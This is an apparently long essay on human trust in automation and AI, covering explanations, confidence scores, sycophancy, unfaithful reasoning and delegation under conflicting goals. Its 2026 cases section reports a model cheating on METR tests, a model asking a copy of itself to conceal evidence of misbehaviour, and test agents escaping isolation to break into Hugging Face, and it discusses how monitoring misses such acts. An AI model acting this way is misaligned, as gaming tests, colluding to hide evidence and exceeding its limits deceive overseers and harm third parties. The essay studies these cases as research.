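For example, the classifier might give a probability of 0.90 for a post containing "Posting" and "God", 0.30 with "Posting" removed, 0.94 with "God" removed and 0.34 with both removed. The simple model then gives "Posting" a weight of 0.60 and "God" a weight of −0.04. The user learns that the classifier relied on a word from the post's header that has nothing to do with religion.

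Ribeiro and colleagues found much the same in a real classifier that labelled 94% of test posts correctly. The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of its training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%. A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many such words, scored 88.6% on the test posts and 69.0% on the web pages. People who saw explanations were good at identifying the second version as the better one, despite its lower test score.

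LIME can mislead when a prediction depends on a combination of features. If the plant's classifier reports a worn bearing only when two frequencies occur together, a simple model fitted equally to all four combinations gives each frequency a weight of 0.5, although neither has an effect alone. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that some predictions may have no faithful explanation of this kind. They consider the method fairly robust to the randomness of the copies, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the sources of uncertainty in fitting the simple model.

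Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably after release, but they don't define trust. In their best-known test, they deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and asked whether they trusted it to work well in the real world. Ten students trusted it before seeing explanations that highlighted the snow, and three did afterward. The number who mentioned snow as a possible basis for its predictions rose from 12 to 25.

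This is good evidence that an explanation can expose a crude flaw to people who know what to look for, since all the students had taken a graduate course in machine learning. But the students saw only a bad classifier, so we can't tell whether explanations would also have lowered their trust in a good one, or whether some became more suspicious just because the researchers asked the same question twice.

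### Accuracy figures and confidence scores

A designer can also tell people how accurate a model is. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 people to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events had wanted to see their dates again. Each person made a prediction, saw the model's and could then switch to it. The researchers told some people that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and gave others no figure. People told 90% or 95% generally switched more often than the rest, although everyone saw the same predictions from the model.

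Halfway through, people learned that the model had got 80% of the cases right so far. Before this, its stated accuracy accounted for 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched. Afterward, it accounted for 1.4%. In a second experiment, with 757 people, a stated accuracy of 90% had no detectably different effect from one of 60% once people learned that the model had got only 55% right. But in a third, with 1,042 people, the stated accuracy still mattered after the same poor result. Yin and colleagues suspect that this was because they had widened the gap, comparing 50% with 90%. Seeing how a model performs therefore weakens the effect of its stated accuracy, but may not remove it.

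It can be sensible to keep believing the figure. Yin and colleagues had calculated it from 500 earlier cases, and participants then saw results for only 20 new ones. If a model gets 450 of the 500 right and then 16 of the 20, its combined record is 466 out of 520, still almost 90%. Participants knew only that the earlier dataset was large, but that gave them good reason to change their minds very little, provided the old cases resembled the new ones.

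People can't tell from a model's accuracy figure which of its predictions to doubt. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, therefore tested confidence scores, which estimate the chance that a particular prediction is right. They asked 72 people to judge from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. People who saw the scores switched to the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, but not when it was lower. People without the scores relied on the model about equally at every confidence level.

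This is what designers hope for, yet the confidence scores did not make people's final answers more accurate. To see why, let *c* be the model's chance of being right on some kind of case and *h* the person's. The best policy is to follow whichever is more likely to be right, for an accuracy of max(*c*, *h*). Suppose half the cases are easy, with *c* = 0.95 and *h* = 0.80, and half are hard, with *c* = 0.55 and *h* = 0.50. The person should always follow the model, and the pair will be right 75% of the time. If her accuracy on the hard cases were 0.70, she could decide those herself and raise the total to 82.5%. In the experiment, people were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence, so relying on their own judgement when the score was low did not help.

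Zhang and colleagues then showed nine more people charts of how much each attribute, such as age or occupation, had contributed to the model's prediction. The charts had no clear effect on trust or accuracy. With only nine people, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect, so it is weak evidence that explanations do not help.

### Explanations that persuade

Earlier experiments had seemed to show that explanations helped. Many used a model that was far better than the participants. In one by Lai and Tan, people who had to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right about 51% of the time on their own, and the model 87%. If someone follows such a model in a randomly chosen share *a* of cases and decides the rest alone, her accuracy is

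0.51 + 0.36*a*.

An explanation can raise a user's score just by making her more compliant, even if the explanation is meaningless. Zhang and colleagues point out that the extra information in one experiment made people accept the model's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed this advantage by choosing cases on which the model was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the model's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words or phrases. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument prepared by the researchers. After screening, about 100 people remained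 in each condition.

On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model alone 84%. With the model's help, people were right 89% of the time when they saw only its answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. The explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy in the other tasks either. On beer reviews and logic questions, they improved people's decisions when the model was right but made them worse when it was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out.

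Bansal and colleagues report in their abstract that explanations made people more likely to accept advice "regardless of its correctness", but their detailed results for book reviews are a possible exception. When the model was wrong about a review, people who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. The researchers suggest that people could recognise most of these mistakes for themselves, and so learned to rely on the model less. This suggests that an explanation is most dangerous when people could not have spotted the error without it.

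People's opinions of the model's help were a poor guide to its value. On the logic questions, 63% of people who saw explanations adapted to the model's confidence called its assistance useful, compared with 45% of those who saw no explanation, yet the two groups were about equally accurate. But explanations do not always improve people's attitudes. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found no evidence that they made people more confident than AI advice alone did.

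A study that reports only higher trust after an explanation does not show whether the extra trust is appropriate, which a designer needs to know. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) excluded such studies from their survey, *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, because nobody can judge this without knowing what the system can do.

### Making people think

People may accept bad explanations because they hardly read them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think: one showed the suggestion only after they had made a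 decision, which they could then revise, another showed it when they clicked a button, and the third showed it after a 30-second wait.

Among people who saw the AI's suggestion immediately, 64% followed it when it picked the wrong ingredient, compared with 48% of those who used designs meant to make people think. In these cases, 8% of people found the right ingredient with immediate suggestions, 27% with the other designs, and 49% with no AI, so the designs reduced the harm from wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs, so we cannot credit the improvement to having people decide before seeing the suggestion.

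Over all the meals, people found the right ingredient about equally often with the immediate suggestions (56%) and the other designs (57%). Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply success rates of roughly 72% and 67% when the AI was right. That difference may be chance, but it suggests that the extra effort led people to reject some good advice along with the bad. Whether this is worthwhile depends on whether following bad advice or rejecting good advice does more harm. A hospital might accept people rejecting five correct suggestions to catch one dangerous error, but a music service would not.

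The designs were also most helpful to people who enjoyed effortful thinking. Across the designs, people who trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a company that chose its design by asking users which system they trusted would probably pick the wrong one.

### Confident, fluent and agreeable chatbots

Language models produce reasons and reassurance along with their answers, so chatbot users see something like an explanation all the time. It appeals to them partly because it is well written. If a new technician describes a fault in muddled sentences, her supervisor may fairly suspect that she doesn't understand it. But a language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong, so someone who treats fluency as a sign of knowledge will trust it more than its accuracy justifies.

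Experience may correct this. For *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh and interviewed four of them. A modern languages student liked ChatGPT's fluency at first but came to find its writing repetitive and empty: "It sounds great if you skim it". A biomedical AI student had begun to trust it for gathering information until he looked up its references and found they did not exist.

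Expressed confidence is more dangerous than fluency because it looks like a measurement. Zhang and colleagues had checked that their model's confidence scores matched how often it was right. Bansal and colleagues had to correct theirs because the original scores, as is common with neural networks, were a poor guide to accuracy. When a chatbot's answer begins "This is definitely", the model has generated those words the same way as the rest of the sentence. Users can learn nothing from them unless someone has measured how often answers with that wording are right. If people respond to such words as Zhang's participants did to high scores, they will follow the chatbot more often without any gain in accuracy.

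A chatbot that agrees with its user more often can seem to improve while it becomes less accurate. Suppose a technician answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time and a chatbot does so 80% of the time, with independent errors. They agree in 56% of cases, and when they agree, she is right 86% of the time. If the chatbot instead repeats her view in a random half of cases, it will agree with her 78% of the time, but its accuracy will fall to 70%, and when they agree, she will be right only 69% of the time. If she judges the chatbot by how often it agrees with her, she will trust the worse version more. Fabes and colleagues similarly propose that flattery may affect trust, dependence and the user's own reasoning, but they offer no data to test this.

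The effect of human-like conversation is less clear. Fabes and colleagues describe experiments from the 1990s, by Reeves, Nass and others, in which people returned a computer's politeness even while denying that computers deserved social treatment. But these were brief encounters with machines that followed fixed rules. In the Edinburgh survey, perceived expertise and ethical risk best predicted trust in ChatGPT, and human-likeness had no significant effect. However, all the students rated the same chatbot, so the survey cannot show whether a warmer or colder manner would change their trust. To test that, an experiment would have to vary the chatbot's manner while keeping its answers equally accurate.

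The survey also suggests that understanding the technology makes people more cautious. Students who said they understood how language models work rated their trust in ChatGPT at an average of 3.06 out of 5, compared with 3.35 for the others. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the students judged their own understanding. Biswas and colleagues found the opposite in people's first ratings of the simulated assistant, so education alone is not a dependable way to calibrate trust.

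### Why stated reasoning may not be the real reason

A user who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask it to explain. The model generates the explanation as new text from the conversation so far, and nothing in this process requires the explanation to describe correctly how the model reached its answer, though it may read like such a description. If the classifier at the plant had a chatbot attached, the chatbot could give an excellent textbook account of bearing wear to explain a label that depended on background noise in the recording.

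Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This has an advantage because the answer can depend on the reasoning, but it need not, since the question itself may already have pushed the network towards an answer. A researcher can test this by adding a hint to the question, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the hint makes the model change its answer to C but its stated reasoning discusses only the subject matter, the reasoning is called unfaithful, because it leaves out something that affected the answer. Language models have failed tests of this kind.

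Like LIME, the hint test changes the input and records what happens to the output. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether LIME's explanations were faithful, using classifiers simple enough that they knew which words mattered, and LIME found over 90% of those words. A chatbot's written explanation of its own answer has not passed even this test, which is limited because simple classifiers least need explaining.

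Unfaithful reasoning undermines trust based on process. An operator who reads an alarm's threshold can predict what the alarm will do at 89 °C and at 91 °C. Someone who reads a model's stated reasoning may think she can predict its answers in the same way, but she has little basis for doing so if that reasoning did not produce the answer she saw. She may also become more confident than someone who saw only the answer and knew that she did not understand it.

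### Answers that are cheap to check

An explanation can still help if it makes an answer cheap to check, even if it is not faithful. Suppose the repair agent orders a seal for a pump that carries corrosive liquid. If there is a chance *p* that the seal is unsuitable, a wrong seal would cost the plant *L*, and a check would certainly catch the mistake at a cost of *k*, the check is worthwhile when

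*pL* > *k*.

If the order has a 10% chance of being wrong and a wrong order would lose £500, checking it is worth up to £50 to the engineer. If she would have to research seals for half a day, checking costs more than that, and it is cheaper to accept the order. But if the agent's explanation cites the line in the manufacturer's datasheet that lists compatible liquids, she can check it in two minutes, and her trust in the agent no longer matters much.

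More information about a model does not necessarily make its answers easier to check. Wischnewski and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who saw more of a model's workings were worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes, possibly because they had too much to take in. Highlighting a word in a beer review shows the reader what influenced the model, but she still has to read the review to find out whether the model's answer is right.

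Bouyzourn and Birch conclude that trust in ChatGPT depends partly on how easily people can verify its work. The students in their study trusted it most for coding and summarising. Coding fits this explanation, since a programmer can test code by running it. But students can also look up a citation in seconds, and citations were among the tasks they trusted ChatGPT with least. Easy checking lets people find out quickly whether they should trust the system, as the biomedical student did when he looked for his references, but it probably does not raise trust by itself.

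People must also make the effort to check. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the AI's explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised. When the AI was wrong, the ingredient with the most carbohydrate was missing from the list but visible in the photograph, so anyone could have compared the two. Yet of the people who saw the suggestion immediately, only 8% found the right ingredient.

People may also overestimate what a successful check shows. They can confirm from the datasheet that the seal is safe for the liquid, but not that the agent chose it for that reason. The agent might have chosen it because the agent's maker earns a commission on the sale, and the next seal from the same supplier might leak.

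## Does trust work differently when the system pursues goals?

Participants in Muir and Moray's pasteurisation plant had to ask whether the pump worked, but never whose interests it served. An engineer who lets the repair agent choose a seal has reason to ask both questions, because an agent that is excellent at finding parts could still favour those that earn its maker a commission. Here, an agent has a goal if it chooses actions by how well they lead to some result, even if it doesn't want anything. That result may not be the one its user has in mind.

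In 2021 Erin Chiou and John D. Lee (of Lee and See) argued that research on trust in automation had mostly taken shared goals for granted and concentrated on calibrating a supervisor's trust. They thought this too narrow now that machines do more by themselves, organisations have fewer layers of management, and people increasingly work beside automation instead of supervising it. Chiou and Lee wanted designers to support a continuing process in which person and machine influence each other. The machine would need what they called responsivity, "the degree to which the automation effectively adapts to the person and situation". They suggested that responsivity and the ability to resolve conflicting goals might matter more than reliability.

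The National Academies made the same criticism in 2022, mainly with military teams in mind. A squadron leader can make some decisions on the ground, but as new information arrives, those decisions may conflict with the goals of other units. An AI system that combines reports from every unit might advise her to wait when everything she can see favours moving. She may then distrust the system even though it performs well, because she cannot easily tell whether it has more information than she does or is pursuing a different goal.

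The assumption that the person and the system share goals is found more in the experiments than in the theory. Lee and See's definition of trust already refers to the person's goals, and Muir's idea of responsibility involved putting another person's interests first. But when an experimenter varies only how accurately a pump runs, participants have no reason to doubt what the pump is for.

### When is it worth delegating?

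Chiou and John Lee analyse conflicts of this kind with situation structures, a tool from interdependence theory, which the psychologists Kelley and Thibaut set out in 1978. A situation structure lists the choices open to two parties and shows how the outcome for each depends on what the other does.

Suppose the engineer needs a new seal. Choosing it herself is worth 2 to her, after allowing for her time. If she delegates the choice, a suitable seal is worth 4 to her and an unsuitable one 0. In the table, the first number is the outcome's value to her, and the second is how well it serves the agent's goal, which in this example is to sell its maker's parts.

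| | Agent picks the most suitable seal | Agent picks its maker's seal |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer delegates | 4, 1 | 0, 3 |
| Engineer chooses the seal herself | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |

If an engineer lets the agent choose a seal, the agent scores 3 on its own goal by picking its maker's seal and only 1 by picking the one that suits her better. An engineer who knows this will choose the seal herself, which gives her 2 and the agent 0. Both would do better if she delegated and the agent picked the seal that suits her, since she would get 4 and the agent 1. If the agent's scores for the two seals were swapped, its goal would no longer conflict with hers, and she would only need to ask whether it is competent.

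*Human-Agent Cooperation to Support Resilience* (Chiou, 2016) uses a similar pair of tables to separate coordination from cooperation. In coordination, both parties prefer the same combination of actions and only have to arrange it, whereas in cooperation their goals may conflict, so each must be willing to give something up for the joint goal. *Toward Interactional Trust for Humans and Automation* (Razin and Feigh, 2019) also uses the structure of the possible outcomes to identify which interactions require trust.

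The engineer usually doesn't know which kind of situation she is in. Let *p* be the probability that the agent serves her, and *r* the probability that it succeeds if it does. If every other outcome is worth 0, delegating is worth 4*pr* on average, and she should delegate when

4*pr* > 2, or *p* > 1 / (2*r*).

At *r* = 0.9, *p* must exceed about 0.56. Making the agent perfect at its job (*r* = 1) would lower the threshold only to 0.50. At *r* = 0.6, *p* must exceed 0.83. If *r* is below 0.5, even an agent that is certain to serve her is not worth using.

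The zero is generous, since an unsuitable seal on a pump full of corrosive liquid could do a lot of damage. If an agent that doesn't serve her costs her *L*, she should delegate when

*p* > (2 + *L*) / (4*r* + *L*).

With *L* = 10 and *r* = 0.9, *p* must exceed 0.88. An agent with more authority can do more harm, so she needs to be surer of its goals even if its skill is unchanged.

Chiou and John Lee also use situation structures to identify when calibrating trust makes no difference. If a person and a machine do well and badly on the same cases, neither can correct the other's mistakes, so how accurately the person judges the machine hardly matters. This may help explain why several experiments, including the one on confidence scores by Zhang and colleagues, improved calibration without improving decisions.

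### What a good record leaves open

Suppose the agent has already ordered 100 parts, and 95 of the orders turned out well. Each time, its maker's part happened to be the most suitable. Starting from a uniform prior, the engineer should estimate *r* as 96/102, or about 0.94.

An agent that served its maker would have placed the same orders with the same results. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely under two hypotheses cannot favour either, so an engineer who put *p* at 0.5 before the first order should still put it there after the hundredth. If a rival makes the most suitable part for the next job, delegating is worth

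4 × 0.5 × 0.94 = 1.88,

which is slightly less than doing it herself. Yet a display of the agent's record would read "95% successful" either way.

Real records are rarely this uninformative. A hundred good orders rule out some goals, such as spending as little as possible regardless of quality, and a few of the orders will probably have involved a small conflict. But one order with a clear conflict can be more informative than all the rest. Suppose that in such an order, an agent that serves the plant would buy the rival's part 90% of the time, and one that serves its maker 10% of the time. Seeing the agent buy the rival's part once raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.9, and delegating a similar order is then worth about 3.4.

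Psychologists who study relationships use the term "strain test" for a situation in which helping a partner conflicts with a person's own interests. If she helps anyway, her partner tends to trust her more. The National Academies suggest that researchers studying human-machine teams could measure cooperation this way, in addition to counting how often people accept a machine's advice. An agent doesn't make a sacrifice as a friend does, but an engineer can still observe whether it passes up an action that would serve its own goal better.

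### Two cases from 2026

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had trouble separating ability from goals when it evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task had ruled out. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

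METR estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours when it followed its usual practice and counted attempts to cheat as failures. The estimate was 71 hours when METR excluded those attempts and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The lowest estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, and METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

The three ways of scoring cheating measure different things. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 63 succeed within the rules, 27 fail within the rules and 10 involve cheating. It keeps to the rules in 90% of attempts (*p*) and succeeds in 70% of those (*r*). Leaving out the cheating attempts gives *r*, or 70%, and counting them as failures gives *pr*, or 63%. Counting them as successes gives 73%, but a user gains nothing from a program that passes a test without doing its job. Someone deciding whether to delegate therefore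 usually needs the strictest figure, 63%. METR's actual data are less complete than this example, because leaving out the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

METR adds that the instructions and exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. The engineer therefore cannot treat *p* as a fixed property of a model.

METR also learned of incidents inside OpenAI, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported them. It said it could become more worried if future models appeared to misbehave much less often, because they might only have become better at evading detection.

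This is less paradoxical than it sounds. Let *d* be the chance that monitoring would catch an agent that doesn't serve its users. If monitoring finds nothing, then

new *p* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)).

A clean record is good evidence only if misbehaviour would probably have shown up in it. If *p* starts at 0.5, a clean record raises it to 0.83 when *d* is 0.8, but only to 0.53 when *d* is 0.1.

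A harder case for OpenAI's monitoring came in July, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its internal systems (Axios, *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, 2026). On 21 July OpenAI said that the agents were its own. It had been testing their hacking ability in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet, but they got out. They then broke into Hugging Face to satisfy the goal of the test, according to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026). According to OpenAI's technical report, as summarised in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026), the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July.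 An unreleased research model was behind most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part in some of it.

The agents showed great skill in doing something neither company wanted. A test of only whether they could break into systems would have counted this as a success. But OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and given them hacking tasks, and it stresses that its products run under different conditions. The break-in is therefore poor evidence of how often an agent ordering pump parts would go so far beyond its instructions. It is much better evidence that an agent's skill and its developer's precautions, even together, do not guarantee that it will stay within the limits people set.

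The case also suggests that *d* was lower than METR's reassurance might imply. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended. Techzine reports that the company acknowledges signs that could have led it to intervene earlier, and that independent researchers found an interest in manipulating evidence in about a fifth of the agents they studied. However, METR had praised OpenAI's monitoring of models in internal use, which may work better than the monitoring of this test did.

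### Machines as teammates

If a machine's goals can conflict with a person's, researchers need to study how people respond to how much it helps them, as well as how often it is right. Chiou's dissertation was an early attempt. Each participant scheduled patients and staff in a simulated hospital while an automated agent worked in another, and the two could share staff. In one version, each side asked the other for staff and could refuse a request. In another, either side could give staff to the other without a request.

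Chiou found that participants gave more staff to a cooperative agent than to an uncooperative one in the first version, and gave them at more useful times in the second. The second version also produced higher joint scores. People responded to how helpful the agent was, which most experiments on reliability do not measure. But both sides still worked towards a joint result, and an agent that withholds staff is not necessarily working for somebody else. Chiou left cooperation between parties with conflicting goals to future research.

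Responsivity is harder to measure. In a later paper, *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Jessica Lee write that they know of no instrument for it and propose five criteria as a start. The machine should have the resources to do its task and warn when it lacks them. It should anticipate what the person needs, make clear who does what, and keep track of changes around it. It should also put shared goals first, even when they conflict with the goals of the person it works with.

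Chiou and Jessica Lee found plenty of support for these criteria in earlier research and no sign of gaps. But a search that combines terms such as "adaptability" and "trust" is more likely to find support for adaptability than arguments against it. The two researchers had also not yet tested the criteria with participants.

The last criterion also makes it harder to say whom an agent serves. If the plant's manager wants the cheapest acceptable seal and the engineer wants the safest, an agent that follows the manager has put the shared goal first in the manager's view, but the engineer may think it ignores her. She could reasonably trust it less while the manager trusts it more, without either of them misjudging it.

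An agent can be responsive without having good intentions. A skilled swindler also anticipates people's needs and adapts to their moods. If an agent adapts well to the engineer but favours parts sold by its maker, its responsivity could make her less likely to check what it buys.

The National Academies recommend that machines be directable as well as transparent, so that people can influence what they do. Being able to direct the agent helps the engineer even if she learns nothing about its goals. If she can cancel an order before it leaves the warehouse, she might lose 1 instead of 10 from a bad choice. The threshold for *p* then falls from 0.88 to 0.65, and she can reasonably delegate despite serious doubts.

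Much of the research on people and autonomous systems working together is called human-autonomy teaming. The review *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (O'Neill and colleagues, 2022) found 76 empirical articles that met its criteria. The studies mainly varied the agent's characteristics, the make-up of the team, the task, the people, their training and how the team communicated. O'Neill and colleagues judged some findings clear and consistent, but called for research into the mechanisms that connect these factors with a team's results. Benk and colleagues collected far more articles on trust in AI, 1,156 in total. The two reviews used different criteria, but the gap between their totals is large enough to support Chiou's earlier remark about a shortage of research on teams.

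Some experiments on people and machines use the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a person secretly controls the machine. This lets researchers study how people respond to abilities that no machine yet has. It can also give participants false expectations of real machines, as *Researching interactions between humans and machines* points out, and it partly turns the encounter into one between two people, with a "mechanical puppet" in the middle. The method is particularly unsuitable for studying goals because participants are dealing with human intentions throughout. The hidden operator understands what they want and normally follows the experimenter's instructions. Such an experiment can show when people treat a machine as cooperative, but not whether a real agent would deserve to be treated that way.

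It is also unclear how far people regard such machines as teammates. Lyons and colleagues expect people to apply their social habits to autonomous machines, but acknowledge that autonomy does not necessarily lead to social responses. People may feel affection for Paro, a robotic baby seal with hardly any autonomy, yet form no relationship with a warehouse cart that chooses its own goals and routes. A 2026 review, *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reports that people tend to see AI as a subordinate and often find working with it less meaningful than working with another person. In the studies it covers, greater autonomy did not consistently help or harm teams, since much depended on how people and machines shared control.

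Lyons and colleagues also cite an experiment with a program that proposed changing a drone's route. When participants could see the reason for the change, they complied twice as often, and the earlier correlation between trust and compliance disappeared. Seeing the reason may have let people judge the decision itself and so depend less on trust in the program. Showing the reason is useful when the person can judge it, but the squadron leader may have no way to check the information her system relies on.

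### Can an apology restore trust?

The National Academies note that failures affect trust more than successes do. In *From 'Automation' to 'Autonomy'*, de Visser, Pak and Shaw (2018) took up Hancock's warning about autonomous systems and proposed giving such systems the ability to build trust and actively repair it, as humans do. After a mistake, a machine might apologise, explain what went wrong or promise to do better.

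Results since then have been mixed. In *Trust repair in human-agent teams* (Kox et al., 2021), people played a game with an artificial teammate that failed to warn them of an enemy. Trust recovered significantly only if the agent expressed regret, and recovered more if it also gave an explanation. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023), a robot made repeated mistakes and then tried apologies, denials, explanations or promises. None fully restored its perceived trustworthiness, and denials were the least effective.

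The success in the first experiment is more troubling than the failure in the second. An expression of regret gives the player no information about whether the agent will notice the next enemy. It is also easy to produce, so an agent that doesn't serve its user can use the same words as one that does. As with the 100 orders, an apology that is equally likely from both agents should leave *p* unchanged. If trust rises anyway, the designer has increased it without improving the machine.

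Not all trust repair is deceptive. Trust can also fall too far, as it did among the people who began to doubt working drones because another drone was faulty. If the plant's classifier mislabels a bearing because of a broken sensor, and a technician replaces the sensor, a message saying so gives people good reason to trust the classifier again. Doubts about a system's goals are harder to settle. If the agent has ordered its maker's seal often enough to raise suspicion, the engineer would do better to limit what it can buy and watch what it does when a rival's seal is best than to rely on its apology.

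### Can people trust a machine, or only rely on it?

Some philosophers would say the engineer is mistaken to ask whether the agent deserves her trust. Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by noting that people may feel betrayed when someone they trusted lets them down, but only disappointed when a thing they relied on fails. On this view, neither an alarm nor an AI agent can betray anyone, because neither has goodwill to withdraw. These philosophers would attribute any meaningful goals and integrity to the agent's developer, which chose how to train it and can answer for the results, and would conclude that people can trust the developer but only rely on the agent.

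The view has practical advantages. It discourages people from treating a polite chatbot as a friend, and it stops a company from blaming its software as it might blame a disobedient employee. It also fits Lee and See's account of purpose, in which an operator considers why the designers built a machine. It describes the plant's alarm almost completely, because the designers wrote every rule the alarm follows.

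Predicting a system's behaviour from its developer's intentions works less well for agents. OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into Hugging Face, and it had tried to prevent them from reaching the internet. Someone who knew only the company's intentions would have predicted the agents' behaviour badly. Predicting it required knowing what result their training and instructions led them to pursue, whether or not one calls that result a goal of their own.

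A defender of the view can answer that *p* is just another kind of reliability, namely how reliably the agent follows its user's wishes. This is a fair answer, and it means that much of the dispute is about words, since Lee and See's definition allows trust in a machine without goodwill and Baier's distinction does not. But an engineer who uses either definition still has to estimate *p* and *r* separately, because an excellent record on tasks without conflict is evidence only about *r*.

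The remaining dispute is over responsibility, and the developer is the right party to hold responsible. OpenAI, unlike an agent, can compensate Hugging Face and redesign the test environment, and after the break-in it promised stricter isolation and closer monitoring. But trusting the developer instead of the agent also requires evidence, which outsiders often have to get from the developer. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published account. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat such an evaluation as formal oversight.

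## Which findings about automation hold for AI, and which do not?

### Endsley's case for continuity

Most people who use an AI system never see its developer's evidence about it. They supervise it much as operators once supervised the automatic controllers in a refinery. Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, expects them to find supervision at least as hard as the operators did.

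In 2017 Endsley summarized decades of research as the automation conundrum. As engineers add automation to a system and make it more reliable, its operators become less likely to notice critical information and less able to take over. She attributes this to a loss of situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. People who only watch a machine tend to lose it because their attention wanders, the displays omit information, and they no longer think the task through. Endsley cites a review that found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing.

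*Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), published forty years after Bainbridge's paper, argues that learning-based systems cause the same problems as earlier automation. People monitor poorly and lose skills because of the job that automation leaves them, and that job is the same whether engineers wrote the machine's rules or trained it on data.

Endsley also describes five ironies of AI. One is that AI still isn't very intelligent. She based this on the ChatGPT of early 2023, which she thought could only rephrase stored information and predict likely words. That description fits current models poorly, but the other four ironies don't depend on it. As AI becomes more adaptive, people understand it less. As it becomes more capable, they get worse at making up for its failings. Its biases become harder to find as it becomes more intelligent, and people find it harder to judge how far to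 trust it as it communicates more naturally. If Endsley is right, better models will make all four problems worse. In *Five AI paradoxes*, a Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority interview, she adds that the ironies matter far more in risky industrial work than in film recommendations.

The conundrum does not imply that more reliable machines cause more accidents. Let *R* be the system's reliability and *c* the chance that its operator catches a failure. The share of cases that end in an uncaught failure is

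(1 − *R*)(1 − *c*).

If the pump plant's classifier is right 90% of the time (*R*) and technicians catch 80% of its mistakes (*c*), 2% of cases go wrong. If an update raises *R* to 99% and the technicians, now bored, catch only 30% of mistakes, 0.7% go wrong. But if the update raises *R* only to 95% and *c* still falls to 30%, 3.5% go wrong, and the plant would have been better off with the old classifier. Endsley's conundrum is that *c* falls as *R* rises, and whether a better machine does harm depends on how fast *c* falls.

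People also seem poor at noticing when their awareness has slipped. In Endsley's meta-analysis of 37 studies, people's ratings of their own situation awareness had little relation to their scores on objective tests. She also cites a study of Tesla drivers in which 46% thought Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% said they had become more complacent. She finds these answers contradictory, but the two shares add up to only 91%, so there may be no driver who gave both. Even a driver who did might be right, because, as Endsley points out, Autopilot can make awareness more variable by letting a driver look around more at some moments and daydream at others.

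### Losing a skill and never gaining it

Some of the clearest evidence that AI can erode skill comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to flag possible polyps. They looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before the system was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards.

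Bainbridge had predicted this kind of decline for process operators. But the researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall. The decline is also surprisingly quick for experienced doctors, which is a reason to replicate the study before relying on the size of the effect.

AI can also prevent people from acquiring a skill. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (Qadir and Mumtaz, 2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students who practised with generative AI did better during practice than students who had never used it, but 17% worse in an exam without it. Unlike Bainbridge's operators, who had years of manual practice before their skills declined, a student who has always had help has no earlier skill to rely on. The harm depended on the assistant's design,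 since a version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided it.

### What the meta-analyses can compare

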